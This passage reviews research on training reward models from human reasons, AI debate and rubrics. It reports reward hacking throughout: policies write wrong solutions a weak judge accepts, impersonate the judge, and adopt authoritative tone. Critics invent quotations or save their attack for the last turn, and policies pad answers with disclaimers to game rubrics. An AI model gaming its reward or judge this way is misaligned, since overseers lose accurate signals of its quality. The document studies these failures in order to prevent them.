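
In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model accepts the reasons as matching a reference. For a model with 14 billion parameters, verdict-only training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training with the stricter reward gave 76.3% accuracy and lowered that share to 29.2%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, however, verdict-only training slightly lowered the share, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

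In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, judged whether other models' reasons matched them, and then matched them best of all the models tested. For HelpSteer3, it based the reference reasons on the experts' comments. For datasets that had only verdicts, it wrote reasons to fit those verdicts, so these references may themselves be after-the-fact justifications.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a method, RM-NLHF, that gives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and a bonus if the critique also matches the human one. A right verdict with poor reasons still gets most of the reward, but adding the bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks.

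The RM-NLHF paper also tested whether human critiques are needed. The researchers labelled 49 model-written critiques as sound or flawed and asked three language models to classify them. Without the human critique, the models classified 73%, 49% and 27% correctly. When given the human critique's main points for comparison, they classified 92%, 86% and 73% correctly. The sample is small, but the results suggest that experts' reasons contain information that a model can't easily supply by itself.

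A developer who can afford to collect reasons for only part of the data should be careful about mixing labels that include reasons with labels that give only a verdict. When the RM-NLHF researchers used the bonus for data with human critiques and trained on verdicts alone for the rest, the results were worse than when they trained on verdicts alone throughout. They got better results by training another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for the remaining data.

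### The effect on the trained policy

Better reasons matter little unless they lead to a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each of their larger reward models and tested the policies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark in which language models judge the answers.

| Training | Score on hard prompts | Score on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward-model training | 12.6% | 41.1% |
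| Reward model trained on verdicts only | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Reward model trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap on hard prompts but not on creative writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative writing prompts often include requirements, such as a word limit, that a verdict-only reward model fails to check.

RM-NLHF provides more direct evidence about length. Its policy won 52% of comparisons with a policy trained on a verdict-only reward model and lost 39%, averaged over four judge models. It also wrote shorter answers, so any bias toward longer answers among the judges cannot explain its advantage, though other surface features, such as tone, could.

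Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, reward models with nearly equal verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%). However, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, against 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The reward rose during training with either model, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

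Across the reward models in that study, policy performance correlated at 0.37 with verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.95 with the share of cases where both the verdict and the reasons were right. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to give matching reasons. The results support checking a reward model's reasons before using it, but they don't prove that better reasons caused the better policies.

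### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A generative reward model may already favour one answer when it starts writing its reasons. If it favours the longer answer and then looks for faults in the shorter one, its reasons can match the experts' even though length determined the verdict.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose DeCert, which checks reasons without human references. They point out that a rationale can resemble a reference and still rely on unsupported claims, or differ from it and be valid. DeCert uses language models to assess whether a rationale's claims are sound, cover the important differences between the answers, and support the verdict under a weighted list of criteria. If every sampled judgement of a pair of answers reaches the right verdict, training favours the judgement with the best reasons.

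Sun and colleagues tested whether the reasons depended on the evidence by editing an answer so that one important issue changed. After DeCert training, a Llama model updated its assessment of that issue in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not show that the reasons reflect the model's actual decision process, since a model can update its explanation without basing its verdict on it.

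Another of their results suggests that something else still affects the verdict. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the trained Llama model picked the same answer 74.2% of the time, up from 61.2% before training. The verdict therefore changed in about a quarter of cases, even though the answers were the same. Some of this may be random variation, but a reason about the answers' content cannot explain a verdict that depends on their order.

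A developer can run a similar test for surface features with the counterfactual pairs described earlier. Suppose a reward model prefers answer A, and its stated reason is that B contains a factual error. The developer removes A's bullet points, which does not affect the error in B. If the verdict changes, the stated reason was not enough to produce the original verdict. The test needs many pairs to separate a real effect from random changes.

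### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

Checking that a judge's reasons make sense often fails to catch a bad verdict, because the reasons often support it. Mikhailov and colleagues used a model trained to recognise what a text implies to infer a verdict from each rationale alone. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the rationale still implied that verdict in 65.8% of cases.

Human annotators found even more coherence when they read a sample of rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the question or the answers. When the judge was wrong, they inferred its verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human verdict from 2%. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with one person's label, which a second person had reviewed, so some of the wrong verdicts may have been reasonable.

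Comparing the rationales with human reasons was more informative. Rationales for wrong verdicts scored 21–23 for how much of people's reasoning they covered, compared with 36–39 for right verdicts. A developer should therefore compare a model's reasons with the experts' reasons or with the answers themselves, because agreement between a rationale and its own verdict is weak evidence of quality. Judging each criterion separately doubled the average length of the rationales, but the verdicts agreed less with people's.

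### Surface features in the reasons

The reasons are also text that a model scores, so the reward model can learn the surface features of good reasons. RM-NLHF's critiques used words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often than a verdict-only model's did, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less often. This may reflect closer attention to faults, but a model could also learn to sound like a severe reviewer.

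A model could also raise its score by giving more reasons. In the example with average precision, a model that gave three reasons, with the two matching ones first, scored 0.5. If it adds two more reasons and only the last one matches, its score rises to 0.65. If neither matches, the score stays at 0.5. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of reasons during evaluation but not during training, so their reward encourages padding the list. The RM-NLHF researchers found that rewarding a model for the share of human points it covered tended to cause such gaming, and chose a measure that also penalises extra points.

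Another risk is that the model gives stock complaints, which are often correct because many answers are wordy or include something irrelevant. A developer could estimate their effect by scoring the model's reasons against checklists from unrelated prompts. Any score the reasons still get comes from complaints that fit almost any answer.

Wang and colleagues checked their matching by comparing the scores from two language models used as matchers, which agreed almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.983$). The choice between the two models is therefore unimportant, but both could be biased toward the same style of criticism. People would have to match a sample by hand to rule this out.

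The experts' reasons may be incomplete too. A reviewer swayed by an answer's length may write only about its content, and GPT-5 is instructed to remove vague remarks that might have revealed the preference. The label then combines a verdict influenced by length with reasons that omit it. A reward model gets the highest reward in such a case by reproducing both, so the training could teach it to conceal a preference for surface features by giving reasons about content.

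MetaRM, the model that predicts the RM-NLHF bonus, has the same weakness as any other reward model. When the researchers trained it only once, its accuracy fell as the generative reward model's critiques changed during training. They had to keep retraining it on new critiques, using the cases with human comments.

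## Taking the verdict from a debate

Reviewers can only write down the faults they notice. In a judged debate, a second participant looks for faults. Two debaters, usually copies of one language model, argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides. The decision can serve as a label for a reward model or be used to reward the debaters directly.

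In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Quanta Magazine describes one of their demonstrations, in which two models could see a picture of the number 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, which had to decide.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. A consultant defending a wrong answer has no reason to mention the faulty step. In a debate, the opponent wins by getting the answer rejected, so it has a reason to point that step out. The judge can then check a specific objection, such as that a total leaves out March, which takes less effort than searching a whole spreadsheet for errors, and neat formatting doesn't answer the objection. For this to work, the opponent must be able to find the fault,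 and the judge must be able to tell a real objection from an invented one.

### The experiments of 2024

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story but the judges could not. Both human and language-model judges answered questions about the story more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Some of that gain may come from the debaters quoting the story, since later work found a smaller advantage when the judge could read the text too.

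In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of question and trained a small Llama model to win debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

They also tried to find out which part of a debate helps:

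| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most 2 points.

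The opponent made more difference to what the models learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before this training. The trained consultant quoted fewer, though the drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models with a different judge. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultant had apparently learned habits that worked on one judge, much as a policy learns the quirks of its reward model.

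### Debate as a source of labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes the hidden text, so the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and must decide whether the answer is correct. A stronger model plays both proposer and critic, and a smaller model from the same family is the judge. The critic can agree or disagree with the proposer, so neither has to defend something it considers false. The original experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers later added mathematics in a post, *When does debate help a weak judge*.

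Their measure is macro-F1. For approvals, let $P$ be the share of approved answers that are correct and $R$ the share of correct answers that the judge approves. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 averages this with the matching score for rejections. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because its score for rejections is zero.

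| Task | Debater and judge | Judge reads the answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
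| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five original pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. Giving the judge a simpler prompt reduced the gain on code from 14.0 points to 7.3.

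In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the rate at which they rejected correct ones roughly unchanged. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for a reward model than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a correct one withholds some reward.

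Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In 94–99% of cases on the same three pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate.

The mathematics results show why consultancy can be a misleading baseline. For the gpt-oss pairing, debate beat consultancy by more than 6 points, but the judge did just as well when it read the answer alone, so a developer who already collects verdicts on bare answers would have gained nothing from debate. The researchers found that the proposer's one-sided defence in consultancy had persuaded judges to accept wrong answers, and debate only reversed that effect.

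Commenting on the post, Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2024 experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours evenly split verdicts, even when they are random. The researchers replied by reporting plain accuracy. On that measure, debate's advantage over consultancy was 10.8 and 10.9 points on the puzzles and 7.6 on code with the larger Qwen models, smaller than the gains in macro-F1. Michael also thought that letting the critic agree makes the procedure closer to an elaborate grader than to a debate. The researchers accepted that their version is not adversarial.

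### When a critic helps the judge

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the original experiments, all three successful pairings met both conditions, and the other two met neither. In those two, the critic's macro-F1 was about equal to the judge's or slightly below it.

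Debate can fail even when models check answers better than they produce them. In all five pairings, the models solved 60–74% of the problems alone and classified answers with 76–91% accuracy. Debate still failed in two of the pairings, because the judge could classify answers just as well without help.

The researchers reviewed transcripts to see whether judges checked the critic's claims, and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the debates they reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's statement as if it were testimony.

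These rates come only from correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges did when the critic misled them. In the later post, with the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, or the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But a judge can also work through a problem and still adopt the critic's conclusion, and the researchers now think that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's skill and that the judge is probably just "rubber stamping" it.

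A developer can test both conditions before paying for debates, using a few hundred answers whose correctness is known. If the critic does no better than the judge, the debates are a waste of money. If the judge copies the critic, the labels contain the critic's mistakes, and the developer should check the critic for surface preferences as closely as they check the judge. The original study covered only five pairings, all within one model family, so the conditions remain a well-supported guess.

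### Training a policy with a critic present

The critics in those experiments had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, rewards the critic for winning. One policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, is both generator and critic. The generator solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stays fixed during training. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether to accept the solution. If a share $r$ of the votes accept it, the generator receives $r$ and the critic $1-r$, apart from penalties for faulty formatting or excess length.

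The baseline had no critic, so the judge read only the solution, and the policy trained on the judge's votes. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, that correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

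The peak accuracies were close, at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate, and 77.3% for a policy rewarded by a program that checked final answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two. The researchers give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate's lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points at its peak, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

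The researchers also varied the judge and the rules, and each setup produced its own faults:

| Setup | What the policy learned to do | How the judge responded |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Write passages that impersonate the judge or a critic, use authoritative language, declare the problem flawed | Its written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial |
| Critic limited to 50–150 words | As critic, point out skipped steps and quibble over the problem's wording; rarely concede | Kept checking step by step |
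| Critic with no word limit | As critic, write much longer critiques | Sided with the critic on almost every problem |
| Weakened judge and a critic | As critic, invent quotations and use bold text and capitals | Was easily swayed |
| Weakened judge, critic and rebuttal | As generator, answer with capitals and accusations | Attended to the mathematics, and accuracy nearly matched that with the standard judge |

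The impersonation appeared in about 90% of the baseline's solutions when training was 30% complete. It did not appear in the debates with the standard judge, perhaps because a critic can point it out.

Another experiment is directly relevant to reward models that learn from pairs. The researchers showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a wrong solution would look worse beside a correct one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it had exploited the judge that saw one solution at a time, because this judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

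Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. The researchers suggest this is because a judge makes much the same errors from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Training therefore favors surface features, since an authoritative tone works equally well in algebra and geometry.

In all these experiments, the judge was a full language model that read every solution afresh, along with any critique. Nobody trained a reward model on the verdicts, so the study shows that a critic can protect a judge during training, but not that the protection survives distillation. It also shows that such a judge is not a safeguard by itself, because the baseline had one too.

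### What sways the judge of a debate

A debate gives the judge more text to read, so style has more opportunities to affect the verdict. The language models that judged the 2024 debates over hidden stories favoured longer arguments even when those were worse and less persuasive, according to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Argument order also affected the models, and they were overconfident, while human judges were underconfident.

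*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last and that its verdicts depended on the labels given to the two sides. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reports a similar problem in a case study where a debate among judging models reached a different verdict after the two answers swapped places.

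A critic trained to win can gain a large advantage from speaking last. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes mathematics debates with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution as inadequate in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it first said the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

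Surprisingly, the proposer's accuracy still rose throughout. The researchers suggest that offering the best available solution remained the proposer's best chance of acceptance, even when the judge was likely to reject it. They report only one random seed, so the result could be luck. Even if it holds, a distilled reward model would have to learn from the verdicts, many of which were wrong.

People can also be swayed by how a debate is argued. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side used unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, longer speeches or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that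 used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average may overstate the danger, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so readers may have been persuaded by that reason rather than by the length.

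Word limits, a random speaking order and simultaneous final statements would remove some of these advantages. But the Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

### The transcript that the reward model never reads

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 debate verdicts and trains an ordinary reward model on them. The judge approved or rejected each answer after reading a critique, but the reward model reads only the question and the answer. If $v=1$ means that the judge approved, the best the reward model can do is estimate

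$$P(v=1 \mid \text{question}, \text{answer}),$$

which averages over all the critiques that might have been written.

For code and mathematics, the critic worked from the same question and answer that the reward model sees, so a sufficiently capable reward model could find the same fault without the critique. It lacks only the computation that went into finding that fault. If the debaters had a document that the judge could not see, the reward model lacks that document too, unless the developer supplies it.

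A small invented example shows what happens to a reward model that can't find the faults. Suppose that 70% of long answers and 50% of short ones are correct, and that the debate verdicts are always right. Suppose also that a critic correctly reports whether an answer has a fault 90% of the time, whatever its length. The table gives the best estimate of the chance that the judge approves:

| What the reward model reads | Long answer | Short answer | Difference due to length |
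|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's length alone | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Length, and a critique that reports a fault | 21% | 10% | 11 points |
| Length, and a critique that reports no fault | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

As in the earlier worked example, the reward model relies on length even though the judge did not. If the critic is sometimes wrong, a critique reduces this reliance but does not eliminate it.

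One advantage of leaving out the transcript is that the reward model can't learn to respond to how the critic wrote. If a judge rejects a correct answer because the critic wrote in capitals, the rejection looks like a random error in the labels, and enough other labels will average it out.

This works only if the critic's success is unrelated to the answer's surface features. The trained critic at Google DeepMind often attacked skipped steps, although the judge was instructed to consider only the final answer. Labels from such debates would probably favour solutions that spell out every step. An answer-only reward model can see those steps, so it could learn to prefer answers that look thorough, which the procedure was meant to prevent.

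### What to keep from the debate

A developer could also keep the critic and distil only the judge, so that the reward model reads a fresh critique of each answer it scores. Or they could distil nothing and have the judge read every answer during training. The call counts below are for one training round of 4,096 answers, the size Step 3.5 Flash uses. They assume one critique per answer and eight votes from a live judge.

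| Method | Model calls per round | What the scorer can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the answer alone | 4,096 scores | The answer | Must find the faults unaided |
| Reward model scores the answer with a critique | 4,096 critiques and 4,096 scores | The answer and any fault the critic found | Can learn to respond to the critic's style |
| Live judge | 4,096 critiques and 32,768 judgements | The answer and critique, with room to work through the problem | Costs the most, and the policy can still learn to exploit it |

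The calls differ greatly in price, since a score takes one quick reading and a live judge may write thousands of words. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 52,500 solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each question at a cost of roughly $500, or about one cent each. A smaller model then judged the results with a single word of output, for about $3 per question. At those prices, critiques for a round of 4,096 answers would cost around $40 and the scores well under a dollar. Sonnet wrote without hidden reasoning, which would have made the critiques cost more.

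Scoring with a critique therefore costs far more than scoring the answer alone, but far less than expert review. It also keeps the most helpful part of the debate, since a single critique gave judges the full benefit in the experiments on labels. But the critic has to be good, because weak critiques lowered the accuracy of Ye and colleagues' smallest reward model.

Arnesen and colleagues came close to building such a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, and it read the debaters' speeches when it judged. Before training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Afterwards it was more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. Their judge was still a very large model, and they tested it on reading-comprehension questions, where it could see the text only through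 quotations in the speeches.

It is less clear whether the critic can stay fixed while the policy improves. Arcadia Alignment sampled many solutions and selected those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, this lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but adding an ordinary, untrained critic prevented the decline. Choosing the most damaging critiques did not clearly help further. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, however, a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and the researchers concluded that the critic must train alongside the generator.

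The two results may both be right. Arcadia Alignment selected among answers the model already gives, for 28 questions in the main experiments, while reinforcement learning can discover tricks that the model would almost never have tried. A developer using best-of-N can probably keep a fixed critic, but one planning a long training run should expect to retrain both the critic and the reward model that takes its output as input.

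### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have trained one reward model on debate verdicts and another on ordinary verdicts and compared their biases. The study of weak judges measured the labels but did not train a model on them. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) turns debates into preference data, but uses it to train a small language model to answer questions, without a reward model. The Google DeepMind researchers mention closer work by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in which a weak supervisor learns from data that strong debaters produce, but they describe it as a study of generalisation from weak to strong models, not of surface features.

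The missing experiment would be fairly simple. One judge would label the same answers twice, once after reading only the answer and once after also reading a critique of it. The developer would train one reward model on each set of labels, and a third on the labels made with critiques, with the critique as an extra input. All three would start from the same model. The developer would then use counterfactual pairs to measure how much each reward model relies on length, tone and formatting. The developer should compare the models at equal spending as well as at equal numbers of labels, because paying for critiques leaves less money for verdicts.

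## Splitting the verdict into a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for a single prompt. The expert chooses the criteria before seeing any answer, whereas in a debate the critic chooses which faults to raise. A language model, called the checker, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines these marks into a score.

For example, one prompt in RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics, comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the prompt's 32-criterion rubric. An answer earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, 9 for not committing to a single diagnosis, and 7 for describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury. It also earns 8 points for repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident.

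A rubric can score any number of answers to its prompt, while an expert's verdict covers only the answers the expert read. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through their data, so each rubric scored about 80 answers.

### The weighted sum

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the checker finds that the criterion describes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The score used by Mahmoud and colleagues is

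$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1. An answer gains points by meeting the positive criteria and by avoiding whatever the negative ones describe.

Suppose someone reports chest pain that spreads to the left arm. A short answer tells them to call an ambulance and lists danger signs. A long answer covers everything except the need to call an ambulance.

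| Criterion | Weight | Points for the short answer | Points for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Lists danger signs, such as breathlessness | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Names three possible causes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends a follow-up appointment | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Uses headings | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives a definite diagnosis | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 40** | | **25** | **28** |

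The long answer scores 0.70 and the short one 0.625. The ambulance criterion has the largest weight, but the long answer makes up for leaving out the ambulance by meeting three easy criteria.

### The case for rubrics

Each check is narrow, so a checker that only decides whether an answer mentions breathlessness should be less influenced by a confident tone than a judge who rates the whole answer. Developers can also see the result of each check, so they can trace a suspicious score to the criterion responsible. With an ordinary reward model, they can detect a preference for length only through tests.

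A rubric also records the expert's reasons in a form that applies to new answers. Each comment in HelpSteer3 is about two particular answers, so a comment that one of them invented a source does not help score a third. However, the worked example shows that a rubric can favour a longer answer even if no criterion mentions length.

### Errors of the checker

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the checker credits criteria that its answers do not meet, or if its answers meet the criteria but get worse in ways the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

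They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap checker and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a more accurate but more expensive one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results but took no part in training. On a separate set of answers, each panel member's decisions had a macro-F1 of about 80% against those of human experts.

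Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the checker's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The weaker checker made about seven times as many of these errors, but both checkers made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required claim, or made a statement on roughly the right topic.

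### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the untrained model with the final medical policy from the run with the stronger checker. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers were more complete (5.63, up from 4.56) but less accurate (4.00, down from 4.85) and much less concise (2.80, down from 5.71).

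The instructions given to judges without rubrics may explain part of this reversal. Those judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and conciseness was one of the five qualities they had to rate.

The researchers looked for a cause in the rubrics by having a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Some criteria require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while others require it to avoid something, such as a false statement.

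| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something must be present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| *of which: safety disclaimers* | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| *of which: mentions of a topic* | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| *of which: specific factual statements* | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Something must be absent | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

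Satisfaction rose most for disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, and much less for specific facts, which require medical knowledge. Rubrics written by people, like machine-written ones, can put most of their weight on what an answer must include. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, that share is 76.1%. An expert can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

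Over the same training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and the number of incorrect claims rose. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "present" criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20) but not a higher share of them (−0.01). The policy may have made more errors simply because it made more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this analysis is correlational. They did not retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the longer answers or the errors.

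### Criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on the weighted sum. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, group $k$ contributes

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in k} |w_i|\Big)\prod_{i \in k} q_i.$$

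In the chest-pain example, suppose the ambulance and the danger signs form one group, the causes and the diagnosis a second, and the follow-up and the headings a third. The short answer now scores 22 out of 40 and the long one 18, because listing danger signs earns nothing without the ambulance.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as advice that would delay urgent care.

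The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and it resembles what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

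| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for relevance to the user | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
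| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score after reading the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. Shortening the answers or giving the critical criteria more weight barely helped. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

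However, adding one criterion to the weighted sum helped almost as much. That criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics had left something out, although the added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. Adding it also to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, so both the way of combining criteria and the gaps in them seem to matter.

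For the overall score, the checker read the whole list and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The resulting policy did as well as ProRubric's, which complicates the case for rubrics. The list may be useful mainly as a reminder of what to consider, and the harm may come from scoring each item separately and adding up the results.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Two language models that compared answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained model. The evaluation used only single replies, although a doctor would often ask a question first. A language model scored both measures, and no clinicians read the trained policies' answers. On earlier HealthBench answers, that model agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65).

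### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt in that step on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a bulleted summary, from raising the score every time.

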